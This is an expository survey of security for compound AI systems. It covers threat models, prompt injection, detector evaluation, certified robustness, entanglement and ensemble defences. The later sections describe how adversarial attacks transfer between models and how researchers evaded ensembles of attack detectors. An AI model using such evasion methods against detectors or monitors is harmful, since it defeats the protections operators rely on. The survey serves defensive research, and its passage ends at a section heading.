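# Protecting systems built from several machine-learning models

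## How several models are combined, and what it means to attack the combination

Many AI systems in everyday use contain several machine-learning models. An antivirus product runs a file past a series of detectors, a bank scores a payment with more than one fraud model, and an office assistant may split a job among several language models. An attacker wants a particular final result, such as malware getting through, a fraudulent payment clearing, or a confidential document leaking, and fooling one model may not be enough to achieve it. Defending these systems is therefore a separate subject, though most of its vocabulary comes from research on attacks against single models.

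A component is one model, or one non-learned processing step, inside a larger system. A composition is any system that combines or passes on the outputs of several models to produce one result. Engineers also speak of "compound AI systems". *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) uses this phrase for several models working together with databases, software libraries and distributed hardware. In its typical example, one stage refines the user's question, another fetches relevant documents, a language model drafts an answer, and a final stage checks the draft before the user receives it.

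### Series, parallel and concurrent

In a series arrangement, or pipeline, each component's output is the next one's input. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) uses the small example of a system that reads cheques. One model finds and crops the part of the photograph that holds the amount in numerals, and a second model turns the crop into digits. If x is the photograph, h1 the cropping model and h2 the reading model, the system's answer is h2(h1(x)). An attacker's changes to the photograph therefore reach h2 only after h1 has processed them. If the tampering shifts the edge of the crop slightly, a change designed for the old crop may stop working.

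Many pipelines branch. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-camera pipeline whose first model detects objects. Images of people then go to a person-recognition model, images of cars go to a number-plate reader, and a summary module collects the results from both. Anything else leaves the pipeline at once. Such a system is a directed acyclic graph, in which the components are nodes, the data flows are edges, and no path leads back to its start. At some nodes, a gate uses the output so far to choose the next branch. Different inputs therefore activate different models, and an attacker who can influence the gate can influence which models run. Li and colleagues hold that most production systems in fields such as video analytics and content moderation still have this multi-model form, despite the rise of large language models.

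A gate can also depend on a model's confidence. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-stage pipeline modelled on what antivirus vendors have disclosed. The first stage compares a file with lists of known malicious byte patterns and known harmless programs. A model then inspects the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malware. The pipeline labels the file harmless if the estimate is very low and malicious if it is very high. Only uncertain files go on to a third model, which judges the program's behaviour in an emulator. The gate is meant to save time, since the first check takes hundredths of a second and the last often takes several seconds.

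A parallel arrangement gives several models the same input and combines their answers into one. Three fraud models might score the same payment, and a rule might block it if two of the three scores are high. This is called an ensemble, though the term also covers models that receive the same input in turn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions a commercial phishing-page detector that uses a parallel ensemble. Each model analyses a different aspect of a page's image, and human analysts handle the cases that the ensemble marks as uncertain.

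In a concurrent arrangement, independent agents handle different requests at the same time. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to act on a task. One agent might process refunds while another books meetings. The system doesn't combine their outputs, so a purely concurrent system is not a composition in the strict sense. Its agents may still share a memory, a set of passwords or the same underlying model, and one attacker may be attacking several of them.

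Real systems mix the arrangements. In a multi-agent system, language-model agents send one another messages and use tools or shared memory. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, describe a common form in which a manager agent derives a subtask from the user's request and gives it to a group of agents with the same role, each of which answers independently. The manager then applies an aggregation rule, such as summarizing all the answers or choosing one, and decides whether another subtask is needed. Each round is an ensemble, and the rounds together form a series.

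### What the attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. If the input is x and the change is δ, the model receives x + δ. Researchers usually limit the size of the change to ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the bars denote a measure of size. Common measures are the largest change to any single pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the number of pixels altered. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which direction of change to each pixel makes an error more likely. The standard attack takes many small steps in those directions and, after each step, reduces the total change to fit the limit if it is too large.

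To attack the cheque reader, the attacker needs a δ that makes h2(h1(x + δ)) wrong. The limit on δ applies to the photograph x, not to h2's input. A tiny change to x can move the crop and so change h2's input a great deal, or it can fall outside the crop and never reach h2.

The size limit reflects research convention more than how attackers behave. For malware, the constraint is instead that the altered program must still run. Researchers reviewed 4,600 pages that the phishing detector's ensemble had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

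Language models are open to a cruder method called prompt injection, in which an attacker places text of any length in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker can type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in an email, web page or document that the model will later read.

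An attacker may also fully control a component. Wang and colleagues consider agents supplied by untrusted third parties and agents on computers that an intruder has broken into. These agents can return any answer to the manager, and several can collude.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, but recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, so a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has not been tested thoroughly.

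When models are combined, these levels apply to each component separately. Collado and Stangl's attacker could only query the cropping model but could obtain a working copy of the reading model. Ponte and colleagues define four attackers on their malware pipeline: one who knows none of it, one who has extracted the byte patterns, one who has extracted the second-stage model, and one who has both. This split is realistic because vendors often install the early stages on the customer's machine and may keep the last stage in the cloud. Li and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows the layout of the whole pipeline and can query each component separately, but has no model's parameters. Attackers in two experiments labelled "grey-box" can therefore have very different powers.

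*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a study of how companies use AI, found that they grant outsiders little access to their models, which may explain why practitioners worry less about such attacks than academics do. Limited access protects language-model agents less. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools need only black-box access.

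### What the attacker wants

Most research is about attacks on correctness, which security engineers call integrity. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, for example to have the system read a cheque for 25.86 as 100.00.

Attacks on availability make the system slow, expensive or unusable rather than changing its answers. An attacker can choose inputs that require as much computation as possible and, in a branching pipeline, can also steer inputs down the branch that uses the most computation. A slow component delays the components before and after it. Work piles up in its queue until earlier components have to stop, while later components sit idle without input.

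Attacks on confidentiality extract secrets, and every component has its own. Banerjee and colleagues list training data, model weights, the documents in a knowledge database and the questions that users submit. *Cascade* (2026) adds the make-up of the pipeline, a secret that only compositions have. Learning it also helps with attacks on the other two goals, because an attacker who knows which models a system contains can obtain copies of the public ones and practise on them.

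### How to read the numbers

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates compare unlike quantities. An attack that works one time in ten scores about 65% if a study allows ten independent tries and counts the best of them. Studies also differ in their judges and in the harmful requests they test. When several models are combined, "success" may mean that one component erred or that the system's final output was wrong, and a high rate of component errors is by itself weak evidence about how often the final output is wrong.

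Evaluating a detector requires both its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that set off an alarm, and its detection rate (or true-positive rate), the share of attacks that do. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a detector with a high AUROC can still give a few clean samples very high scores,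 and those samples determine where the threshold has to be set. The robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean nearly 160 false alarms an hour.

Many studies report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) both explain their choice of measure by noting that clean inputs vastly outnumber attacks in ordinary traffic. If an agent reads 10,000 documents and ten contain an injection, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for at most ten true ones. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. When *PromptShield* (2025) compared detectors of prompt injection, PromptGuard had the highest AUROC of the older detectors, at 0.874, but InjecGuard did better at low false-positive rates. At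 a 1% false-positive rate, InjecGuard still caught only 20.4% of attacks, while the paper's own new detector caught 94.8%.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If each of N independent checks has false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates this for a detector that scans a 2,000-word document in 402 overlapping windows. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, 98% of clean documents would set off an alarm. Similarly, a pipeline of five components, each with its own detector at 1%, would flag about 5% of clean requests if the detectors' errors were independent.

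A figure reported at a 1% false-positive rate also depends on the clean data used to set the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its thresholds on the same clean data it used for the evaluation, which makes the detectors look better than they are, as the paper acknowledges. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets one threshold on a curated collection of prompts and another on prompts from real users, then measures the false-positive rate on fresh prompts of each kind. This procedure is closer to what an operator faces.

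### From the single model to the system

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) argues for treating the whole system as the target. It draws on a full-access examination of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities found there often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Failures also spread from one model to another. When one model let an invalid input through, later models had to process data they were never meant to handle. The paper recommends an end-to-end threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what abilities they might have, and how a failure in one component could lead to failures in others. It adds that each extra component could also make an attack harder by giving the attacker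 another obstacle to overcome. The paper gives no counts and does not name the systems, so its findings amount only to expert testimony.

Interviews from the same period suggest that practitioners already thought in these terms. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups, who were asked to draw their systems. Six described several uses of machine learning within a pipeline, or several pipelines. One said that "the models are chained one after the other". These accounts do not match the research of the time, which mostly studied one model in isolation. However, 15 interviews at small firms cannot show how common such chains are, and two multinational companies had declined to take part.

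Ponte and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that work on evading Windows malware detectors still dealt almost exclusively with isolated models. They added that testing parts in isolation can underestimate a system's security, because early components may weaken an attack before it reaches the model under test, or overestimate it, because attackers may concentrate on the few samples that get past every stage.

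There are four broad views on how to defend a composition. The first is that engineers should secure each model separately and rely on this to make the whole system secure. The second is that the models should check one another, so that an attacker must fool several at once. The third favours a single defence layer around all the models, shared software that monitors every component's traffic and can log, block or change it. The fourth is to restrict what may pass from one model to the next. These approaches can be combined, but they compete for money and computing time, and the choice among them depends largely on questions that experiments can address. Does an attack on one model reach the system's output? Do the links between models create weaknesses that no single model has? Can monitoring be consistent across components that differ in kind and in owner? After an attack, can anyone tell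 where it entered the system?

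## The case for securing each model separately

The first of the four views is that a composition should be defended the way companies usually build it, model by model. A model's owner knows its training data and has full access to its internals, so they are better placed than anyone else to test it, harden it and replace it when it fails. On this view, if every component withstands attack, the whole system will too. A component with a precise statement of which attacks it withstands could also be used in other systems without further work.

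Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, illustrate the appeal of separate models with a system that captions photographs. One model detects objects, a second turns the detected words into 500 candidate sentences, and a third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. Separate teams can build and test the three models, and other products can use the object detector. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a production platform that routes calls to each model independently, so a team can try a new version of one component without changing the others. This cut experiment time from weeks to hours, and it lets a team withdraw a vulnerable model just as quickly.

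### Hardening and certifying one model

The most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. For each training example x with correct answer y, an inner search looks for the perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that raises the model's error the most. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the error on x + δ. Training thus looks for the θ that minimises the average, over the data, of

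max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ).

The protection from adversarial training is only as general as the inner search for attacks. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) point out in *LipSSD* that adversarial training for object detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one size limit and one loss function, and may not carry over to others. They also found that it left room for improvement on attacks absent from training, where a detector with an altered architecture scored up to 15 points higher than a standard detector with the same adversarial training.

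A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size, the radius, can alter the model's answer on a given input. One way to get such a proof uses the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ. Suppose that L = 1 and that the model's top score leads the runner-up by 0.6. A change of size 0.3 can lower the top score by at most 0.3 and raise the runner-up by at most 0.3, so no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse their order. Computing the exact L of a deep network is intractable, so developers instead build the network from layers that each have a constant of 1, which lowers its accuracy. Lébé and colleagues left out transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because nobody has settled how to constrain their attention layers in this way.

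A second method, randomized smoothing, needs no special architecture. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the average output cannot change much.

The software that produces certificates can itself have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore presents a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof, though only for simple, densely connected networks.

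### The rule that would make the parts add up

To combine certificates, an engineer needs to know how much one stage can enlarge a change before passing it to the next. Suppose a chain has two stages, f1 followed by f2, and that at an input x, ‖f1(x + δ) − f1(x)‖ ≤ L1‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ e. Stage two then receives a change of at most L1 × e. If stage two has a certificate of radius L1 × e at the point f1(x), its answer cannot change, so the whole chain has a certificate of radius e at x. This argument requires both stages to use the same norm.

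With e = 0.1 and L1 = 3, stage two needs a radius of 0.3. The required radius grows quickly with the number of stages. Three stages that each magnify changes by 3 turn a change of 0.1 into 0.3, then 0.9, then 2.7, so the model after them, which makes the final decision, needs a certificate of radius 2.7. If that model's radius is only 0.3, it protects the original input only against changes of up to 0.3/27, or about 0.011. If the stages pass on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the largest change to any pixel, a radius of 2.7 covers every possible image, so a model with that certificate would have to give the same answer to all of them.

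Ordinary layers can have a factor of 3. One that Lébé and colleagues left in their detector has exactly this bound, because each value in it feeds up to nine overlapping windows and the square root of nine is three.

The product of the stages' constants is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every stage magnifies the same change as much as it can. Suppose the first stage triples one coordinate of its input and divides the other by three, and the second stage does the reverse. Each stage has a constant of 3, so the bound is 9, but the chain returns its input unchanged, so the true factor is 1. Real stages rarely cancel exactly, but the gap between the bound and the true factor tends to widen with every stage added.

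### Cropping, thresholds and routing

A jump in the output removes a certificate altogether, whereas looseness only weakens it. For example, a threshold might output 1 for scores above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the score moves from 0.499 to 0.501, the output changes by 1, which is 500 times the change in the score. Between 0.4999 and 0.5001 the factor is 5,000, and no finite L1 covers every case. Routing has the same problem, since a tiny change in a confidence score can send an input down a different branch. Cropping does too, because moving the cheque reader's crop by one pixel turns black to white along the edge of every digit.

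Object detectors contain several such steps. They discard low-scoring boxes, then apply non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. Lébé and colleagues did not constrain these steps or the part that places the boxes, and they tested their detector with attacks instead of certifying it. They say certified defence of object detection is still at an early stage.

An engineer can check how far each input's score lies from a gate's threshold. If the score is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker can move the score by at most 0.3, the gate's output stays the same and the next stage is unaffected. A gate therefore blocks small changes completely when the score is far from the threshold, but gives no protection when it is close.

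The alternative is to certify the chain as though it were one model. *Detection as Regression* (2020) applies smoothing to a complete detector, including its thresholds and non-maximum suppression, and derives a guaranteed range for each edge of the box. For the cheque reader, such a range would limit how far the crop can move, and the digit reader would then need a certificate against shifted crops. *COMMIT* (2024) extends smoothing to a system that combines camera images with laser distance measurements. The drawback is that replacing any component invalidates a certificate for the whole chain, and easy replacement was one of the main reasons for defending the components separately.

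### Certifying sensors and rules together

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the most complete demonstration of joined certificates in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, a first version of which circulated in 2020. They studied a two-stage design. In the first stage, neural networks called sensors each estimate the probability of one statement about the input, such as "this is a stop sign" or "this has an octagonal border". In the second stage, a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal", combines the estimates into a final probability.

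The sensors get their certificates from randomized smoothing. If g is a sensor's averaged probability, σ the standard deviation of the noise and C the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, the probability after the attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A matching formula gives the upper limit. With g = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, the probability is at least 0.78 after a change of length 0.25 and at least 0.61 after one of length 0.5.

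The certificate for the rules must bound how far the final probability can move when each sensor's probability varies within its own limits. The two bounds then combine as in the magnification rule, with the first stage's output range becoming the second stage's permitted input range. Because the sensors pass on probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, there is no jump between the stages. In an example from the paper, a stop-sign sensor's probability could fall to 0.3 under attack, which is too low to certify. The sensors for the octagon and the word "STOP" stay above 0.9, and once the rules combine all three, the stop-sign probability cannot fall below 0.7.

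Certifying the rules takes a lot of computation. The final probability is a ratio of two sums over every combination of true and false statements, and the number of combinations doubles with each statement. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing such sums, a #P-hard problem. Their algorithm assumes the engineer can compute them. It bounds the two sums separately, using adjustable multipliers; any setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound, and the algorithm searches for a tight one. With 25 sensors this took 5.39 seconds per image. Smoothing relies on random samples, so each sensor's bound has a small chance of being wrong. Yang and colleagues made that chance small enough for all the bounds to hold together with 99.9% confidence.

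The main test used 12 types of German road sign, with 3,888 test images and 13 extra sensors for attributes such as shape. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the system provably keeps the correct answer. Taking the best noise level for each method, the results were:

| Length of the attacker's change | Smoothed model without rules | Sensors with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
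| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

Adding rules gives a useful gain in certified accuracy when the attacker makes small changes, but almost none when the changes are large. The gain is much bigger when the defender has underestimated the attacker. With noise of 0.12 and a change of 0.50, rules raised certified accuracy from zero to 73.2%. Yang and colleagues report similar gains on four other image datasets.

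They also tested the design on 4,810 news articles about nine companies, where three language models extracted share prices and price changes, and a rule required the figures to agree. No good certificate existed for the language models, so they assumed a limit on how far the models' outputs could move. With a limit of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 94.7% to 100%, and with a limit of 0.9, it rose from 38.4% to 58.8%. The certification therefore covers only the rules, and there is no proven limit on how far an attacker could move the models' outputs by editing an article.

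The result is mixed evidence for defending each model separately. It proves that certificates from different stages can combine into one certificate for the whole system. But the chain has only two stages, and the designers chose a second stage they could analyse. Much of the improvement also comes from sensors correcting one another, which is the idea behind the second view.

### Compositional certification since 2025

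*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the magnification rule to language-model pipelines. It assigns each layer i a gain g_i, the most by which the layer can magnify a change, and a margin m_i, the size of change below which the layer's decision stays the same. For each layer, m_i is divided by the product of the earlier layers' gains, and the pipeline tolerates any change smaller than the lowest of these values. A gate has a gain of zero as long as the change stays within its margin, so layers after the first gate do not affect this limit. In a worked example with seven layers, the tolerance is 0.12, the margin of the first layer. A proof assistant has checked the theorem for two layers; the extension to any number of layers relies on a written proof.

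The difficulty arises where text enters the system, because there is no natural way to measure the size of a change to text. The first certificate therefore covers only a declared, finite list of rewordings, and does not cover an attacker who inserts new instructions. In Koomullil's tests, the certificate also required changes of meaning to move the model's internal representation of the text further than harmless rewording did. That held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

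*GenOS* (2026) addresses the replacement of a model, tool or agent in a pipeline. Each layer gets a bound on how much its behaviour departs from what the next layer relies on. The theorem adds these bounds instead of multiplying them, which suits long pipelines far better. If five layers each contribute 0.02 and the starting point is the same, the probability of any final outcome covered by the certificate shifts by at most 0.10. However, the guarantee compares the new system with the old one, so if the old system was open to an attack, the new one may be too.

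Automatic verification of connected networks has made less progress. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) tested three verification programs on a property of two neural networks connected in sequence. Two programs timed out after an hour. The third reported that the property did not hold, probably because it had found a counterexample.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) use measured error rates instead of analysing the worst case, because network verification works only at modest sizes. For a system that steers aircraft along taxiways, they tabulated how often the vision model errs in each lighting condition, then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The model estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. This method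 can handle a network of any size, but the tables describe ordinary images and don't measure how often the model errs on images chosen by an attacker.

A certificate for one component also depends on what the others deliver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general approach, assume–guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees something about its output if an assumption about its input holds. The engineer must show that the previous component's guarantee satisfies that assumption. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) shows what can happen when an input assumption fails in a two-stage system for assessing crop damage. The second model's results were stable when noise affected only the first model's images. When the noise reached the second model's own input,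 its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 1, fell from 0.893 to 0.570. The second model was not itself robust to noise. Its results had been stable because a preprocessing step supplied clean images, and the system would lose that stability if the step failed.

The rules for joining certificates are sound, and some now have machine-checked proofs, but none of these papers certifies a chain of large models against arbitrary changes to its input.

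### Entanglement

The main objection to this view, that learned components do not stay separate, predates all of these certificates. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) made it in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on experience at Google, and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose one model's scores have always been slightly too high, and a second model that uses them has learned to compensate. If the first model's team corrects the scores without warning, the second model starts to err. That team may not know the second model exists, because other systems often read a model's output from logs without its owner's knowledge.

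Retraining the later model does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a driving system in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and others use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They lowered the distance model's error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors on its new output. One car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, although a second pedestrian detector's score barely changed on the same measure. The new distance model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

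These losses are in ordinary accuracy, and Wu and colleagues changed the distance model's training objective without hardening it against attack, so their result bears on security only indirectly. But adversarial training also changes how a model behaves on clean inputs. A team that hardens its own model can therefore degrade another team's model further down the chain, because that model learned from the old behaviour.

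Systems built on language models can also get worse when the underlying model changes. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a stronger underlying model modestly improved a general-purpose agent on the AstaBench benchmark but made several specialised agents worse. Often the supplier makes the change, and the model's owner works for another company and has never seen the system that depends on it. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described systems that improved or deteriorated after a model update even though their own code and prompts had stayed the same.

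Kästner and colleagues trace entanglement to a lack of specifications. A module that calculates tax is either right or wrong for a given income, so correcting it cannot make the whole system less correct. But nobody can specify what an object detector should output for every photograph. In one of their examples, from earlier research, removing a detector's mistakes made the final caption worse, because the system added a person to the caption for a picture of a teddy bear. This undercuts the promise that a certified model can serve as a well-specified, reusable part, because a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong or useless to the next model.

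Defenders of the view can reply that software engineers have long worked with imperfect specifications and know the remedies. Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system as well as its parts, and letting components communicate only through controlled channels. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input signal until someone has fully vetted the new version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) puts each upgrade through compatibility checks, a sandbox and a trial run alongside the old version, with the option of rolling it back.

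Testing of this kind can be effective. *AgentEval* (2026) checks every step of an agent's work after an update. In simulated updates, it caught 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Tests of the final output alone needed four times as many cases for the same statistical power. Its results in a pilot were less clear, with 8 genuine regressions, 12 borderline cases and 3 false alarms. In one incident, a reworded prompt damaged an account-lookup step and the steps after it, and the team reversed the change within hours.

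The reply resolves the objection about accidental damage, but anyone who makes it must concede that someone has to be responsible for the whole system. The reply is weaker against an adversary, because regression tests cover only the cases that testers thought of, while an adaptive attacker can search for an input crafted for the whole pipeline, which no component's owner has reason to try.

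## The case for letting models check one another

The second view is that several models are harder to attack than one. If they all examine the same input and the system acts on their joint answer, an attacker has to fool most of them with a single input. No model then needs to be very strong, as long as the models have different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues' road-sign system got part of its strength from this effect.

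### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an attack fools each of three models 10% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly two models fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five models, this drops to about 0.9%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 uses the same reasoning to show that if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added.

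If three models all fail on the same 10% of inputs, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra models use more compute without reducing errors. Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose each pair of models fails together on a different 5% of inputs, and all three never fail at once. Each model belongs to two pairs, so it still fails 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 15% of the time.

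A stricter rule for attack detectors is to raise the alarm if any one of them fires. The attacker must then evade all three, which would happen only 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent. This rule also produces more false alarms, since each detector adds its own. Under either rule, the benefit depends on how often the models fail together.

### Correlated errors among language models

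Researchers usually measure this dependence by the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If every pair among N models has correlation ρ, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models, a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models. This number approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so with ρ = 0.4, even a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a matching limit for the error rate, which approaches a fixed level above zero as more equally correlated models are added to the vote.

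In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second, and Kohli counted the majority answer from 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters with the same individual error patterns. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

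Using models from different developers barely helped. Their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of models from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than plain voting on another. Many of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't necessarily wrong. But the panel was worth just as little, 2.0 independent votes, on a separate test with fixed correct answers.

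The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kohli's models are no longer the strongest available, but this trend gives little reason to expect better models' errors to be less correlated.

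Other measurements point the same way:

| Source | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, the best single model 90.5%; models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasting | Errors of three models correlated at 0.74–0.82, against a typical 0.1–0.3 among people |
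| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) | Finding software that uses cryptography | Five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones |

On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but counting votes could not identify the correct answer.

Voting works better when the models' wrong answers differ. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the correct answer can get the most votes even if fewer than half of the models reach it, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out. An attacker can remove this advantage by steering every model towards the same wrong answer. All of these figures also concern ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker can search for inputs on which the models fail together.

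### Transfer

Transfer is the tendency of an input crafted to fool one model to fool others too. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar cues, so a change that hides a cue from one model often hides it from others. This is why an attacker can prepare for an attack on one model by practising on a substitute.

The 2.8% figure doesn't hold when attacks transfer between models, because it assumes that the models fail independently. For example, an attack might still fool each of the three models 10% of the time, but an input that fools one might have a 50% chance of fooling each of the others, and an input that fools two a 50% chance of fooling the third. The majority vote would then be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model.

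*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measured how often attacks transferred between three detectors of adversarial images. The first detector was a classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. The second did the same using the inner layers of the protected network, and the third checked whether that network's final hidden layer looked statistically unusual. The table gives the share of images built to evade one detector that also evaded another.

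| Images built to evade | Evaded image classifier | Evaded inner-layer classifier | Evaded statistical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical check | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Anyone who had beaten either classifier had nearly always beaten the statistical check too, without trying.

### Ensembles of weak defences

He and colleagues then attacked all three detectors together, with an input flagged if any one of them detected an attack. They treated the ensemble as a single model by taking the highest of the three detectors' scores as a combined score and adding "flagged as an attack" to the classifier's possible answers. They then used a standard search to look for a small change that would produce a wrong answer other than "flagged". The average change had a Euclidean length of 0.11 without any defence and 0.18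 with all three detectors, which is about 60% more but still invisible to a person.

Warren He and colleagues also broke two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One of them, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers unaware of it, but He's team evaded it on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, evading the combined defence required a change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On colour photographs, the combined defence required a smaller change than colour reduction alone, 0.60 against 0.95.

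The other defence joined a general classifier to a set of specialists, each trained on a group of classes that attacks tend to confuse. He and colleagues used one penalty term for each classifier in their search, and made all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong class. This required changes 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier. The ensembles therefore did force attackers to make larger changes, but the changes needed for a single classifier were very small. The tests used about 100 small images from each dataset and gave the attackers full knowledge of the system, so the result doesn't show how well an ensemble resists someone with less access.

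One response was to use far more models. *ATHENA* (2020) reports that two or three image transformations are rarely effective against every attack, and proposes combining many weak defences, each a classifier trained on images altered in a different way. An attacker must then fool a larger and more varied set of classifiers at once. The attacker can still do this by adding one penalty term per classifier, although the search is slower.

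### Different tasks instead of more votes

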